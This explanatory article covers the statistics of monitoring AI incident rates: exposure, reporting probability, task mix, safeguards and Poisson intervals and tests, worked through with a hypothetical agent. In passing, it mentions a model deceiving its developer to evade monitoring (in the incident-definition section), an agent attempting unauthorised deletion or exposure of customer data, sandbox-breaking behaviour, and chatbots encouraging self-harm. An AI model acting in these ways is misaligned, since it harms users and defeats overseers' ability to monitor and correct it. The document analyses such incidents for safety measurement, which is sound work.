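# Monitoring AI incident rates when the quality of a model cannot be measured directly

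## Incidents, exposure and the Poisson model

AI incident monitoring means recording the failures and harms that AI systems cause once people are using them, and drawing conclusions from the record. Often people want to know how reliable or safe the system itself is. A developer needs to know this to decide whether to keep a model in service, an insurer to set a premium, and a regulator to decide whether to step in. None of them can measure reliability or safety directly, so they have to infer it from a list of things that went wrong.

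Testing before release fills part of the gap. According to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, underwriters of AI policies often rely on simulation tests of how likely errors are. But a test covers only the situations its designers thought of, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists emergent behaviour, adversarial attacks and unforeseen uses among the sources of failure that such tests can miss. Testing also faces what McGregor and Hostetler (2023), in *Data-Centric Governance*, call the data paradox. Assessing a system's reliability requires data that resemble its real working environment, but the obvious source of such data is a system already operating there. They suggest starting with realistic substitute data and a narrow scope, then widening the scope as real data come in. Even then, the test data go out of date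 as the world changes. For example, a vision system that tracks vehicles will have to handle car models that did not exist when its engineers tested it.

Incidents come from the real environment, which is a great advantage, but a bare list of them supports very few conclusions. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* describes AI-driven losses as hard to price, partly because insurers have so little claims history. Some history is now accumulating. Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, describes a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which businesses that deploy AI systems barely appear so far. This could mean that deployers run little risk, that few of them have used AI heavily enough to have had a loss, or that their losses stay private. An underwriter would charge very different premiums in these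 three cases, and the incident count cannot distinguish between them.

### Incident, exposure, rate, quality

An *incident* is a countable event in which an AI system causes harm or fails in a way specified in advance. The definition has to be chosen before counting starts, because existing definitions can give different counts for the same month of operation. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, includes alleged harms and near harms. The OECD, an intergovernmental body that publishes standards on AI, requires that harm occurred. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, covers some cases before any harm occurs, such as a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring and so materially raises the risk of a catastrophe.

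A failure that recurs can be counted as one incident or many, and the choice can change a count by orders of magnitude. Sidhu and colleagues treat this as an open problem. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched the AI Incident Database for cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. For 2025 they found 12 matching entries, which they estimated represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm. Nearly all of those instances came from two entries that each summarised many cases. Either way of counting can work for comparing two periods, provided the analyst uses the same one for both.

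*Exposure* is the amount of "opportunity for harm to occur", as Mengesha and colleagues put it. It can be measured in miles driven, tasks completed or conversations held. Calendar time is usually a poor measure, since a system can have ten times as many users in December as in January. Raaj (2026) points out in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* that mandatory reporting for self-driving cars yields reliable incident rates per distance travelled. For most other AI systems, the public has incident databases but no measure of exposure. Raaj argues that such databases cannot measure risk without data on how widespread the systems are and how often their incidents are reported.

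The *incident rate* is the expected number of incidents per unit of exposure, where "expected" means the average over many imagined repetitions under the same conditions. The rate is therefore a property of the system in its setting, and the ratio an analyst computes from one month's log is only an estimate of it. *Quality* is the system's underlying reliability or safety, which affects the incident rate but cannot be observed directly. A *proxy* is an observable quantity used in place of an unobservable one. Incident monitoring uses the incident count as a proxy for the rate, and the rate as a proxy for quality.

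The chatbot case shows that a count can rise while the rate falls. Mengesha and colleagues estimated the number of conversations in which US users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the number in which the chatbot responded badly. Bad responses rose by two thirds, from about 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, but conversations tripled, from about 4 million to 12 million. The number of bad responses per conversation therefore fell from 0.6 to 0.33.

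That fall should be treated with some caution, because the figure of 4 million bad responses is an estimate, not a count. It multiplies ChatGPT's user numbers by the 0.15% of weekly users who, according to OpenAI, show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, then by a share of undesired responses inferred from OpenAI's tests of successive models, and extends the result to every other chatbot. The harm figure is therefore the exposure figure times an assumed failure rate, and the improvement was one of the inputs. When the team put rough uncertainty ranges on the estimates, the combination of a falling rate and rising use received a weight of 58.6%. The case illustrates well why exposure matters, but it is weaker evidence about chatbots themselves.

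### The Poisson process

Suppose that an analyst does have a real count and a known exposure. The count is still partly luck. A system whose quality never changes will have good months and bad months, and any inference from counts needs a model of how much they vary by chance. The usual first choice is the Poisson process, which takes its name from the French mathematician Siméon Denis Poisson. It rests on three assumptions:

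- Incidents arrive independently, so that one incident makes another neither more nor less likely.
- No two incidents happen at exactly the same moment.
- Incidents arrive at a given rate, λ per unit of exposure, and in the simplest version this rate stays constant.

Let E be the exposure and m = λE the expected number of incidents. The probability that the count N comes out at exactly n is then

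P(N = n) = e^(−m) m^n / n!

where e is about 2.718 and n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n (with 0! = 1). Take an imaginary fleet of self-driving cars with a rate of 0.5 crashes per million miles, and let it drive 4 million miles, so that m = 2. The formula gives a probability of 0.135 for no crash at all, 0.271 for one, 0.271 for two, 0.180 for three, 0.090 for four and 0.053 for five or more. The fleet would have a spotless record in about one such period in seven and a record of five or more crashes in about one in nineteen, with the same cars and the same software throughout.

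The mean and the variance of a Poisson count both equal m. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root, the standard deviation, measures the typical size of a chance fluctuation. The standard deviation is 10 when m = 100, a tenth of the mean, and 2 when m = 4, half the mean. Counts of rare incidents are therefore noisy relative to the mean, which is a problem because the incidents people most want to know about tend to be rare.

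The equality of mean and variance also lets the analyst check the model. If exposure is steady but the variance of the monthly counts is far larger than their mean, the Poisson model leaves out some source of variation. This excess variance is called overdispersion. Forecasters of road accidents have long used Poisson models, and *Artificial Intelligence for Emergency Response* (2023) lists the forced equality of mean and variance as one of their drawbacks.

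### Why start there

The Poisson formula follows from a picture that fits many AI systems well: a very large number of opportunities, each with a very small chance of failure. Imagine k tasks, each of which fails with probability m/k, independently of the rest. The chance that none fails is (1 − m/k)^k, and as k grows this approaches e^(−m), which is the formula for n = 0. For n failures, multiply three things:

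1. the number of ways to pick which n tasks fail, which is close to k^n / n! when k is large
2. the chance that those n tasks all fail, (m/k)^n
3. the chance that all the others succeed, which is again close to e^(−m)

The factors of k^n cancel and the Poisson formula remains.

Real tasks differ in difficulty, so the equal chances look like a weak point. They turn out to matter little. A theorem in *Fundamentals of Stein's method* (2011) covers independent events with unequal probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, whose sum is m. If an analyst uses the Poisson formula to find the probability of any statement about the total, such as "four or fewer", the error is at most

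min(1, 1/m) × (p₁² + p₂² + …)

For a million tasks that each fail with probability 1 in 100,000, m is 10 and the error is at most 0.00001. If the tasks are very unequal, so that 10,000 hard ones each fail with probability 1 in 2,000 and account for five of the ten expected incidents, with the other five spread over the remaining 990,000, the bound rises only to about 0.00025. The survey *Poisson approximation* (2019) lists insurance and reliability theory among the fields where this approximation has important uses.

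The theorem requires failures to be independent and each task to have a small chance of failure, so it does not apply to a system that fails one task in three.

### The observation equation

Analysts rarely see all incidents, so the model needs a term for those that go unrecorded. A standard property of Poisson processes makes this easy. If incidents follow a Poisson process and each has the same chance of being recorded, independently of the others, then the recorded incidents also form a Poisson process, with the rate multiplied by that chance.

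Paiva and Tewari (2022), in *Methodology for Testing and Evaluation of Safety Analytics Approaches*, use this property to simulate accidents at industrial work sites. Tasks arrive as a Poisson process, some share of them are unsafe, and some share of the unsafe tasks lead to an incident, which can be a near miss. The incident count is then Poisson, with a mean equal to the number of tasks multiplied by the two shares. In their busiest source of incidents, workers carry out 17 tasks a day, up to 55% of them unsafely, and 4% of the unsafe tasks lead to an incident. At the 55% rate, that makes 0.374 incidents a day, or roughly 137 a year. The imaginary site manager cannot see the unsafe share, much as the user of an AI system cannot see its quality.

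Paiva and Tewari simulated 100 years at this site with identical settings. The yearly number of near misses of this type had a median of 70, with 5th and 95th percentiles of 57 and 85. Because the settings did not change, a rise from 57 one year to 85 the next would be random variation, though a manager might look for a cause.

Their simulation assumes that every incident enters the record. For AI systems in use that is seldom safe, so the filter needs one more stage. The *reporting probability*, r, is the chance that an incident which happened is detected and enters the record. With it, the relation between what an analyst sees and what the analyst wants to know is

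**expected recorded incidents = reporting probability × exposure × incident rate**

or, in symbols, m = r × E × λ(q, c). From here on m is the expected *recorded* count, and the Poisson formula applies to it unchanged. The notation λ(q, c) is a reminder that the rate depends on the system's quality q and also on its conditions of use c, among them the *task mix*, the shares of different kinds of task that the system meets. The equation puts into symbols a complaint of Mengesha and colleagues, that raw incident counts run together the propensity to report, the scale of use and the frequency of harm per use.

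Only the recorded count is certain to be available, and its expected value is the product of the number of tasks, the incident rate and the fraction of incidents reported. Eight expected reports from a million tasks could mean a rate of 10 incidents per million with 80% reported, or 16 per million with half reported. More data of the same kind would give a more precise estimate of the product but leave its factors unknown.

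Reading quality off a count therefore takes several assumptions, and each can fail:

- The exposure may be unknown, as it usually is to people outside the company that runs the system.
- The reporting probability may be low or may shift, for example when a company installs better monitoring or the press takes an interest.
- Incidents may come in clusters, because thousands of copies of one model share the same flaws.
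- The system may change, since developers update models often and do not always announce it.
- The setting may change around an unchanged system, as users bring it harder tasks or attackers learn its weak spots.

### A running example

In this hypothetical example, a company operates an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The agent completes one million tasks every month. The company defines an incident as an action that deletes or exposes a customer's data without permission, and it uses the same definition throughout. The log contains 10 incidents in the month before an update to the agent and 4 in the month after.

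| | Month before the update | Month after the update |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Recorded incidents | 10 | 4 |
| Recorded incidents per million tasks | 10 | 4 |

Exposure is known and equal in the two months, an advantage most outside observers lack. The log doesn't show whether the company's monitoring caught the same share of incidents in both months, or whether customers gave the agent the same kinds of work. It is also possible that nothing changed and the second month had fewer incidents by chance. The company wants to announce that the update cut serious errors by 60%. How much of that claim do the counts of 10 and 4 support?

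## How a model's hidden quality sets its incident rate

Suppose the company ran each version of its agent long enough that luck no longer mattered, logged every incident, and found rates of 10 and then 4 per million tasks. The drop would mean that customers were losing less data, but it wouldn't by itself show that the agent had improved, because the rate also depends on the work customers bring and on whatever stands between the agent's mistakes and their data.

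### Quality as a hidden state

Statisticians call an unobservable quantity, such as a model's quality, a hidden state. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) uses one to model a company that runs an AI agent. The agent has reliability θ in a given week, and each session fails with probability φ(θ), which falls as θ rises. If there are V sessions that week, the company should expect V × φ(θ) failures. This is λ(q, c) from the observation equation, with θ in place of q and the conditions of use, c, held fixed.

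θ has no natural unit. "Twice as reliable" means nothing until someone ties the scale to an observable quantity, such as a reviewer's score, and another choice of score would give φ another shape.

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, also model risk as hidden, with separate states for a system's data, hardware and model. They define risk as expected harm, the sum of each possible outcome's severity multiplied by its probability. Under this definition, a model has no risk level of its own, because the probabilities depend on where and how people use it. They concede that behaviour alone may not reveal how much risk comes from each component.

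### What a usable proxy needs

The incident rate is a usable proxy for quality if it falls as quality rises, the fall is large enough to distinguish from chance, and nothing else changes the rate. The first condition is the easiest to meet, because incidents are failures and a better model has fewer of them when everything else is fixed.

Hospital death rates show how a proxy can fail the second. For over 20 years, people have used a hospital's overall mortality, adjusted for the patients it treats, to judge the quality of its care. In *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios*, Hogan, Zipfel and colleagues (2015) had experienced doctors review 100 deaths at each of 34 English hospital trusts. The doctors judged only 3.6% of the deaths more likely than not to have been avoidable. At that share, a hospital with 1,000 deaths a year that prevented half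 of its avoidable ones would save 18 people. The standard deviation of a Poisson count with a mean of 1,000 is about 32, so even this important improvement would be hard to distinguish from chance. The study found very little connection between the mortality ratio and avoidable deaths. A ratio ten points higher went with an increase of 0.3 percentage points in the share of deaths that were avoidable, with a 95% interval from −0.2 to 0.7. The doctors agreed with one another only moderately, so their own measure of quality was noisy too.

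An AI company can avoid much of this problem by how it defines an incident. If the company in the running example counted every lost file, customers' own mistakes might make up most of the total. It instead counts only deletions and exposures by the agent, so a better agent should visibly lower the number.

Even a well-defined count becomes less responsive as the system improves. Zhang and Esposito assume that each further gain in reliability prevents fewer failures than the one before. If every round of engineering halves the expected monthly count, a fall from 64 to 32 is four times the standard deviation of the first count, which is 8, while a fall from 4 to 2 is only one standard deviation. Both rounds are equally successful, but the second improvement will often not be visible in a single month's log.

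### The task mix

The third condition fails most often because users change what they ask for. Let w₁, w₂ and so on be the shares of the different types of task, and p₁, p₂ and so on the probability that a task of each type ends in an incident. The overall rate per task is then

λ = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

Software engineers call the set of shares an operational profile. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as a probability distribution over the inputs a system receives in actual operation, and notes that the same software can therefore be much more reliable for one group of users than for another. Zhao (2026) gives an example in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. A user whose questions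 were nine-tenths of the first kind would see it fail about 13% of the time, and a user with the opposite mix would see it fail about 41% of the time.

Another hypothetical update makes the company's agent better at everything. Routine tasks now cause 1.5 incidents per million tasks, down from 2, and hard tasks cause 40, down from 50. Customers notice the improvement and trust the agent with harder work, so hard tasks grow from 10% of use to 30%.

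| | Share before | Incidents per million before | Share after | Incidents per million after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine tasks | 90% | 2 | 70% | 1.5 |
| Hard tasks | 10% | 50 | 30% | 40 |
| All tasks | 100% | 6.8 | 100% | 13.05 |

The rate before the update is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 50 = 6.8 per million. Afterwards it is 0.7 × 1.5 + 0.3 × 40 = 13.05 per million. The overall rate has nearly doubled even though the agent improved on both types of task. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. It is a particular danger here because the improvement itself can cause the change in use.

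Task mixes do change this much. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. The share spent operating software rose from 14% to 21%, and the combined share for writing and data analysis roughly doubled to 20%.

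The users matter as well as the tasks. Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month and subject, by users in the same broad occupation group. Sessions by apparent novices ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users with at least intermediate knowledge of the task. Verified success meant that a model read the transcript, judged the session successful and found hard evidence, such as passing tests. An influx of novices could therefore raise the failure rate of an unchanged agent. In February 2026 Anthropic had already suggested that a change in users might help explain why Claude Code's longest stretches of work had become somewhat shorter since mid-January. The number of users had doubled between January and mid-February.

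### Reweighting to a fixed mix

If the company knows the incident rate for each type of task, it can calculate what the overall rate would have been had the mix stayed the same. With the old shares, the new agent's rate is 0.9 × 1.5 + 0.1 × 40 = 5.35 per million, 21% below the original 6.8. With the new shares, the old agent's rate would have been 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 50 = 16.4, and the new agent's 13.05 is 20% below that. The observed rise of 6.25 per million is therefore an increase of 9.6 from harder work minus a reduction of 3.35 from the better agent.

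The choice of mix hardly matters here because both types of task improved by similar proportions. It would matter if the update had raised the incident rate on routine tasks from 2 to 3 per million and lowered the rate on hard tasks from 50 to 40. The overall rate would then rise from 4.4 to 4.85 for a customer with 5% hard tasks, but fall from 16.4 to 14.1 for one with 30%. Whether that update made the agent more reliable overall depends on the mix.

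Reweighting requires the type of every incident, which an investigation will usually establish, and the number of tasks of each type, including tasks without incidents. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) describes how to keep such counts for self-driving cars. The operator sorts inputs into classes, calculates each class's share of the total, and keeps updating the counts while the system runs. One car's data covers too little of the world to keep these shares current, so the method pools counts from the whole fleet. For Claude Code, Anthropic had a model read each transcript and assign the session to one of nine kinds of work. Anthropic checked the labels against automatic records, and more than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code contained code changes.

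Each type of work also has to be narrow enough that its tasks stay comparable over time. In Anthropic's data, the estimated price of the average code-fixing task on a freelance marketplace rose by about 32% over the seven months. If higher-priced tasks are also riskier, the average code-fixing task was riskier in April than in October, and reweighting by type of work would not account for the difference.

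Narrow task types each contain few incidents, which makes changes in their rates hard to detect. At a million tasks a month, the company should expect 1.8 incidents on routine tasks and 5 on hard ones in the month before the update, and 1.05 and 12 in the month after. At the old mix of tasks, the update lowers the rate by 1.45 incidents per million, but the chance error in a one-month comparison has a standard deviation of about 3.1. The company would need about 19 months of data on each side of the update for the improvement to reach twice the standard deviation, and few AI systems stay unchanged for that long.

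Hospitals have used this kind of adjustment, called case-mix adjustment, for decades. Pitches, Mohammed and Lilford (2007), in *What is the empirical evidence that hospitals with higher-risk adjusted mortality rates…*, collected 51 comparisons between adjusted mortality and direct measures of care. Better care went with lower mortality in 26 comparisons and with higher mortality in 9, and the other 16 showed no correlation. Pitches and colleagues call it a fallacy to attribute whatever variation remains after adjustment to quality, because patients differ in ways that no record captures and hospitals apply definitions differently.

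*Case-mix and the use of control charts in monitoring mortality rates* warns that adjustment may also mislead when the link between a patient's characteristics and the risk of death changes over time, or when particular kinds of patient go to particular hospitals. AI systems could easily have the second problem. If customers send their most delicate jobs to the newest model, it will look worse than its predecessor within every type of task.

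### Safeguards, averages and dormant defects

A company can also lower its incident rate without changing the model. Suppose the model behind the running example's agent attempts 100 unauthorised deletions or exposures per million tasks, and a filter stops 90% of them, so ten get through. If the update only improves the filter so that it stops 96%, four get through. The log then shows the same fall from 10 to 4 that the company wants to announce.

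The announcement would be true if "the agent" means the model together with the filter, since customers who always use both do have a safer product. Anyone who runs the model without the filter still faces 100 attempts per million. Some companies sell both versions. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes two products built on the same underlying model. Fable has safeguards that pass queries on some topics to a less capable model, which happens in under 5% of sessions on average, and Mythos lacks some of these safeguards. A low rate of cyber misuse for Fable would therefore be weak evidence of a low rate for Mythos.

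Counting safeguard blocks does not solve the problem. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing, and described the new safeguards as equally robust. Such a drop could come from fewer dangerous requests or fewer false alarms, and the total doesn't distinguish between them.

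People who watch an agent work are also a safeguard. Among Anthropic staff, Claude Code's success rate on the most challenging tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. If some of the earlier interventions caught errors before they did damage, a count of damaging errors would understate how much the agent had improved.

Quality also has several dimensions, and a single incident rate averages over them. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) reports results for agents on easy, medium and hard tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. Accuracy fell as tasks got harder, but most models coped with faults and changes in the environment about equally well at all three levels. Some models gave more consistent results on hard tasks, probably because they failed in the same way each time. An incident rate that counts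 both wrong answers and poor recovery from faults could stay level while one kind of failure became rarer and the other more common.

An average can also hide which tasks improved. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) compares a model before and after reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful attempts. The trained model succeeded more consistently on tasks the original could sometimes solve, but it could solve few new ones. Its average rose, but a customer with mostly the hardest tasks would have noticed little improvement.

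Finally, a defect adds to the rate only when something triggers it, so a program with many defects can still be very reliable in use. Zhao cites an older study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation on average. Removing a hundred such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, a tenth as many as removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years.

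In the formula for λ, a defect of this kind has a large p and a tiny w. If the conditions that trigger it have never occurred, w has been zero so far, and the incident record is the same whether p is zero or one. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes such a weakness in its self-driving cars. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request a confirmation check first. This had worked during smaller power cuts. In December 2025 an outage hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and the cars met more than 7,000 dark signals in one day. Their requests piled up, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo's cars had driven over 100 million fully autonomous miles by then. More miles under ordinary conditions would have made the estimate of the ordinary rate more precise, but would not have shown what happens when thousands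 of signals fail together.

### A test on a deployed agent

Zhang and Esposito had both a complaint count and a separate measure of quality for their agent, Zara, which interviews job candidates by voice and video for the recruitment company micro1. Between March and August 2026, reviewers watched 2,611 recorded interviews in 14 batches about two weeks apart. They scored each interview in nine areas, such as delays, conversation structure and audio quality, and the mean of the nine scores serves as an index of reliability. They also flagged critical failures, such as a dropped session or audio badly out of sync with the video.

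After adjusting for a change in reviewers, Zhang and Esposito found that reliability rose by 0.53 standard deviations from late March to 10 August (a standard deviation here is the typical spread of scores between interviews). The raw index rose by only 0.002 standard deviations a month, because a second main reviewer joined in May and scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower than the first. Both reviewers worked on nine of the batches, so Zhang and Esposito could estimate the gap and remove it. As a check, they looked only at scores from the first reviewer, who had scored part of every batch. Her scores rose at a similar pace, though this check would not detect a gradual change in both reviewers' standards.

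Critical failures, by contrast, rose from 2.8% of interviews in March to a peak of 6.3% in early May, then fell to 2.5% by August. Around a large update on 12 April, the index rose by 0.20 standard deviations while critical failures rose by 4.7 percentage points. The update may have fixed old faults and introduced a new one. A defect in the recording system may also have made some interviews look worse than they were. In either case, a company that watched only the index would have seen an improvement while critical failures were becoming more common.

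The task mix also changed, with software jobs growing from 17% of interviews in March to 27% in May. The recordings aren't labeled by job type, so Zhang and Esposito could not reweight the results to correct for this. They think a change in candidates is unlikely to explain the whole improvement, partly because the areas that improved were the ones engineers had worked on. For example, the share of interviews with a fault in conversation structure fell from 63% to 23%.

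They also estimated how quickly such an evaluation goes out of date. If the company stopped reviewing interviews and made no further updates, it would take about five weeks (95% interval 1 to 21 weeks) for its uncertainty about the index to grow as large as the change around the April update. This estimate is rough, applies to one agent, and depends heavily on a single jump in late May that the company's change log does not explain. That jump accounts for most of the movement between logged updates, and without it the index is consistent with no drift between them. The general mathematics of ageing evidence is covered later, with rates that change over time.

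The complaint count comes from micro1's support desk. Between 5 May and 17 September, candidates filed an average of 46 interview-related tickets a day. The daily number rose slightly, which could be due to chance, while the number of interviews roughly doubled. Tickets per interview fell by about 7% a month. Relative to tickets about technical issues, interview-related tickets fell by about 10% a month. The second comparison has an advantage because both kinds of ticket come from the same users through the same system, so a change in how staff sort tickets should affect both.

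The fall in tickets supports the reviewers' view that the agent was getting better, but we can't tell from the tickets by how much. Zhang and Esposito write the expected number of complaints per session as π × φ(θ), where π is the reporting probability, so a fall in complaints can come from either factor. The mix of candidates changed over the summer, as referrals dropped from 79% of applicants for jobs posted in April to 44% for those posted in August. Zhang and Esposito suspect that people without a contact at the company complain more readily. If so, the change pushed the number of tickets up, but nobody measured this effect. Even if π were constant, we would need to know the curve φ to convert a 10% drop in complaints into a change in θ.

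Even the agreement on direction is weaker evidence than it looks, because both measures moved fairly steadily one way over the summer, as many unrelated measures would. The ticket record also starts in early May, when critical failures were close to their peak, so it covers almost none of the spring deterioration. Checking whether complaints rose along with critical failures would have been a stronger test.

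### When the rate in use is what matters

One can reply that most of these problems arise from assessing the agent separately from its use, which many decisions don't require. An insurer pays for incidents that happen. If 30% of the hypothetical customers' tasks will still be hard next year, it should price next year's policy on 13 incidents per million rather than the reweighted figure of 5.35, which describes a mix of work that no longer exists. Zhao goes further and argues that reliability should always refer to specified users and conditions. In one of Zhao's illustrations, a company accepts a customer-service model for billing disputes only if it can be 95% confident that fewer than 2.5% of those conversations end in a serious failure.

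This reply is right about the insurer, but other decisions need the separate parts. The developer has to choose between keeping the update and going back to the old version, and relying on the overall rate, which nearly doubled, would lead it to the wrong choice. A new customer with 60% hard tasks should expect 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 40 = 24.6 incidents per million, a rate neither the developer nor the insurer has observed. Both calculations depend on the failure probability for each type of task, which the company has to estimate from a handful of incidents or none.

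## Estimating a steady rate from few incidents or none

If the agent's incident rate is constant within each month and the log misses nothing, each month's count differs from the number expected at that rate only by chance. With counts as small as 10 and 4, that difference can be large relative to the count.

### The estimate and its interval

The usual estimate of a rate is the count divided by the exposure, n / E, which gave 10 and then 4 incidents per million tasks for the company's agent. Under the Poisson model, this rate makes the observed count most probable, but many other rates make it nearly as probable. A count of exactly 4 has a probability of 0.195 if the expected number is 4, 0.168 if it is 3, and 0.091 if it is 7.

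An interval shows which rates are compatible with the count. The standard one dates from 1936, when Garwood, in *Fiducial Limits for the Poisson Distribution*, worked out exact limits for the expected number m. The 95% version has an upper limit U and a lower limit L that satisfy

P(N ≤ n, if m = U) = 0.025 and P(N ≥ n, if m = L) = 0.025

The chance of a count as low as the observed count n would be less than 1 in 40 if the expected number were higher than U, as would the chance of a count as high as n if the expected number were lower than L. Most statistics software can compute these limits from the chi-squared distribution. L is half the 2.5% point with 2n degrees of freedom, and U is half the 97.5% point with 2n + 2 degrees of freedom. Dividing both by the exposure gives the limits for the rate.

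For 10 incidents the interval runs from 4.8 to 18.4, and for 4 incidents from 1.1 to 10.2. A common shortcut, the count plus or minus 1.96 times its square root, gives 0.1 to 7.9 for 4 incidents, which is too low at both ends. The shortcut works well only for counts above about 30.

The 95% attached to the second interval describes the method used to compute it. Over a career, at least 95% of the intervals an analyst computes this way will contain the true value. This does not mean there is a 95% chance that the agent's new rate lies between 1.1 and 10.2. Porter (2025), in *Confidence intervals for the Poisson distribution*, emphasizes this distinction, arguing that the interval describes the measurement and that a probability for the rate itself requires a prior, which two people may not share. Porter compared Garwood's interval with many alternatives, including two that particle physicists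 invented, and recommends Garwood's.

When counts are small, the interval can contain the true expected number more than 95% of the time. Counts are whole numbers, so the limits cannot be right exactly 95% of the time, and Garwood chose to err on the side of caution. McMaster University's *Confidence Intervals for the Mean of a Poisson Distribution* explains the effect. The upper limit is never below 3.69, its value for a count of zero, so it cannot be too low when the true expected number is smaller than that. For the imaginary fleet with an expected 2 crashes per period, the interval is wrong only if six or more crashes occur. That happens 1.7% of the time, so the "95%" interval is right 98.3% of the time.

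The interval narrows as incidents accumulate. The right way to combine months is to add their incident counts and add their exposures. Porter warns that averaging the intervals can go wrong. If the updated agent kept having 4 incidents a month for a year, the company would have 48 incidents in 12 million tasks and an interval of 2.9 to 5.3 per million.

### Comparing the two months

Two intervals can overlap even when the difference is clear, so the overlap between the two months' intervals doesn't settle whether the rate changed. A direct test uses the split of the company's 14 incidents between the two months, which had equal numbers of tasks. If the rate was the same in both months, each incident was equally likely to fall in either, so the split should look like the result of 14 tosses of a fair coin.

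This works because the unknown rate cancels. For any two Poisson counts with rates λ₁ and λ₂ and exposures E₁ and E₂, once the total is fixed, the first count follows a binomial distribution in which each incident has probability

E₁λ₁ / (E₁λ₁ + E₂λ₂)

of belonging to the first period. If the rates are equal, this is simply the first period's share of the exposure, which here is one half. The probability of 4 or fewer heads in 14 tosses is 1,471 / 16,384, or 0.090. A split of 4 and 10 the other way round would have been just as surprising, so the two-sided p-value is 0.18. An agent that hadn't changed at all would produce a split at least this uneven in almost one pair of months in five.

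The company therefore has not shown an improvement by the usual 5% standard. After 10 incidents in the first month, it would have needed 2 or fewer in the second (p = 0.04), and 3 would not have been enough (p = 0.09).

The same calculation gives an interval for the size of the change. The new rate could be anywhere from 9% to 139% of the old one, so the company's 60% is the middle of a very wide range, from a 91% cut to a 39% increase.

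The update may still have worked. If it lowered the true rate from 10 to 4 per million, comparing one month before the update with one month after would produce a p-value below 0.05 only about 27% of the time. With about three months on each side, the test would detect a cut of this size about 80% of the time.

The coin-toss test is also somewhat too cautious. Krishnamoorthy and Thomson (2004), in *A more powerful test for comparing two Poisson means*, propose dividing the difference between the two rates by its estimated standard deviation and calculating how often chance alone would produce a ratio at least that large. In an old example they use, a sample of clover seed taken before shipping contains no weed seeds and an equal sample taken on arrival contains three. The coin-toss test gives a p-value of 0.25, and theirs gives 0.088. For the company's agent, the ratio is (10 − 4) / √14,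 or 1.60, which gives a p-value of about 0.11 under a normal approximation. The evidence looks a little stronger than it did under the coin-toss test, but the p-value is still above 5%.

When exposures differ, the definition of a two-sided p-value can determine whether a difference is significant at the 5% level. *exactci* (Fay, 2026), the documentation for a statistics package, compares 2 events in 17,877 units of exposure with 10 in 20,000. Doubling the smaller tail probability gives a p-value of 0.061, while adding up the probabilities of all outcomes no likelier than the observed one gives 0.042. An analyst should choose between the two definitions before looking at the data. They agree when exposures are equal, as in the company's case.

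### Adding a prior

The company would probably rather know how likely it is, given all its evidence, that the new rate is below 5 per million. Calculating this requires a prior, a probability distribution over possible rates that represents the company's beliefs before it saw the month's data. Using Bayes' theorem, the company multiplies the prior probability of each rate by the probability of the observed count at that rate, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. The resulting distribution is called the posterior.

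For Poisson counts the convenient choice is a gamma prior, which has two settings, a and b, and a density proportional to λ^(a−1) e^(−bλ). The probability of n incidents in exposure E is proportional to λ^n e^(−Eλ). Multiplying the two gives

λ^(a+n−1) e^(−(b+E)λ)

which is another gamma distribution, with a + n in place of a and b + E in place of b. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, use this update for software failures. It has a simple reading. The prior counts as if the analyst had already seen a incidents in b units of exposure, and the data are added on top. The average rate moves from a / b to (a + n) / (b + E).

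Three analysts look at the month after the update, which had 4 incidents in a million tasks. The first vaguely expects a rate of around 10 per million. The second has four months of records showing a rate of 10 per million for the old version, and believes that updates seldom change the rate much. The third trusts internal tests that put the new version's rate at 2 per million, and treats them as equivalent to data from four million tasks.

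| Prior | Average rate before the data | Average rate after the data | 95% range after the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague (1 incident in 0.1 million tasks) | 10 | 4.5 | 1.5 to 9.3 |
| Sceptical (40 incidents in 4 million tasks) | 10 | 8.8 | 6.4 to 11.6 |
| Optimistic (8 incidents in 4 million tasks) | 2 | 2.4 | 1.2 to 3.9 |

The sceptic and the optimist have seen the same log, but their ranges don't overlap, because each prior carries four times the weight of the data. With more months of data, the data eventually outweigh the priors, but slowly. If the agent keeps having 4 incidents a month for two years, the sceptic's average will be 4.9 and the optimist's 3.7, while the analyst with the vague prior will have 4.0.

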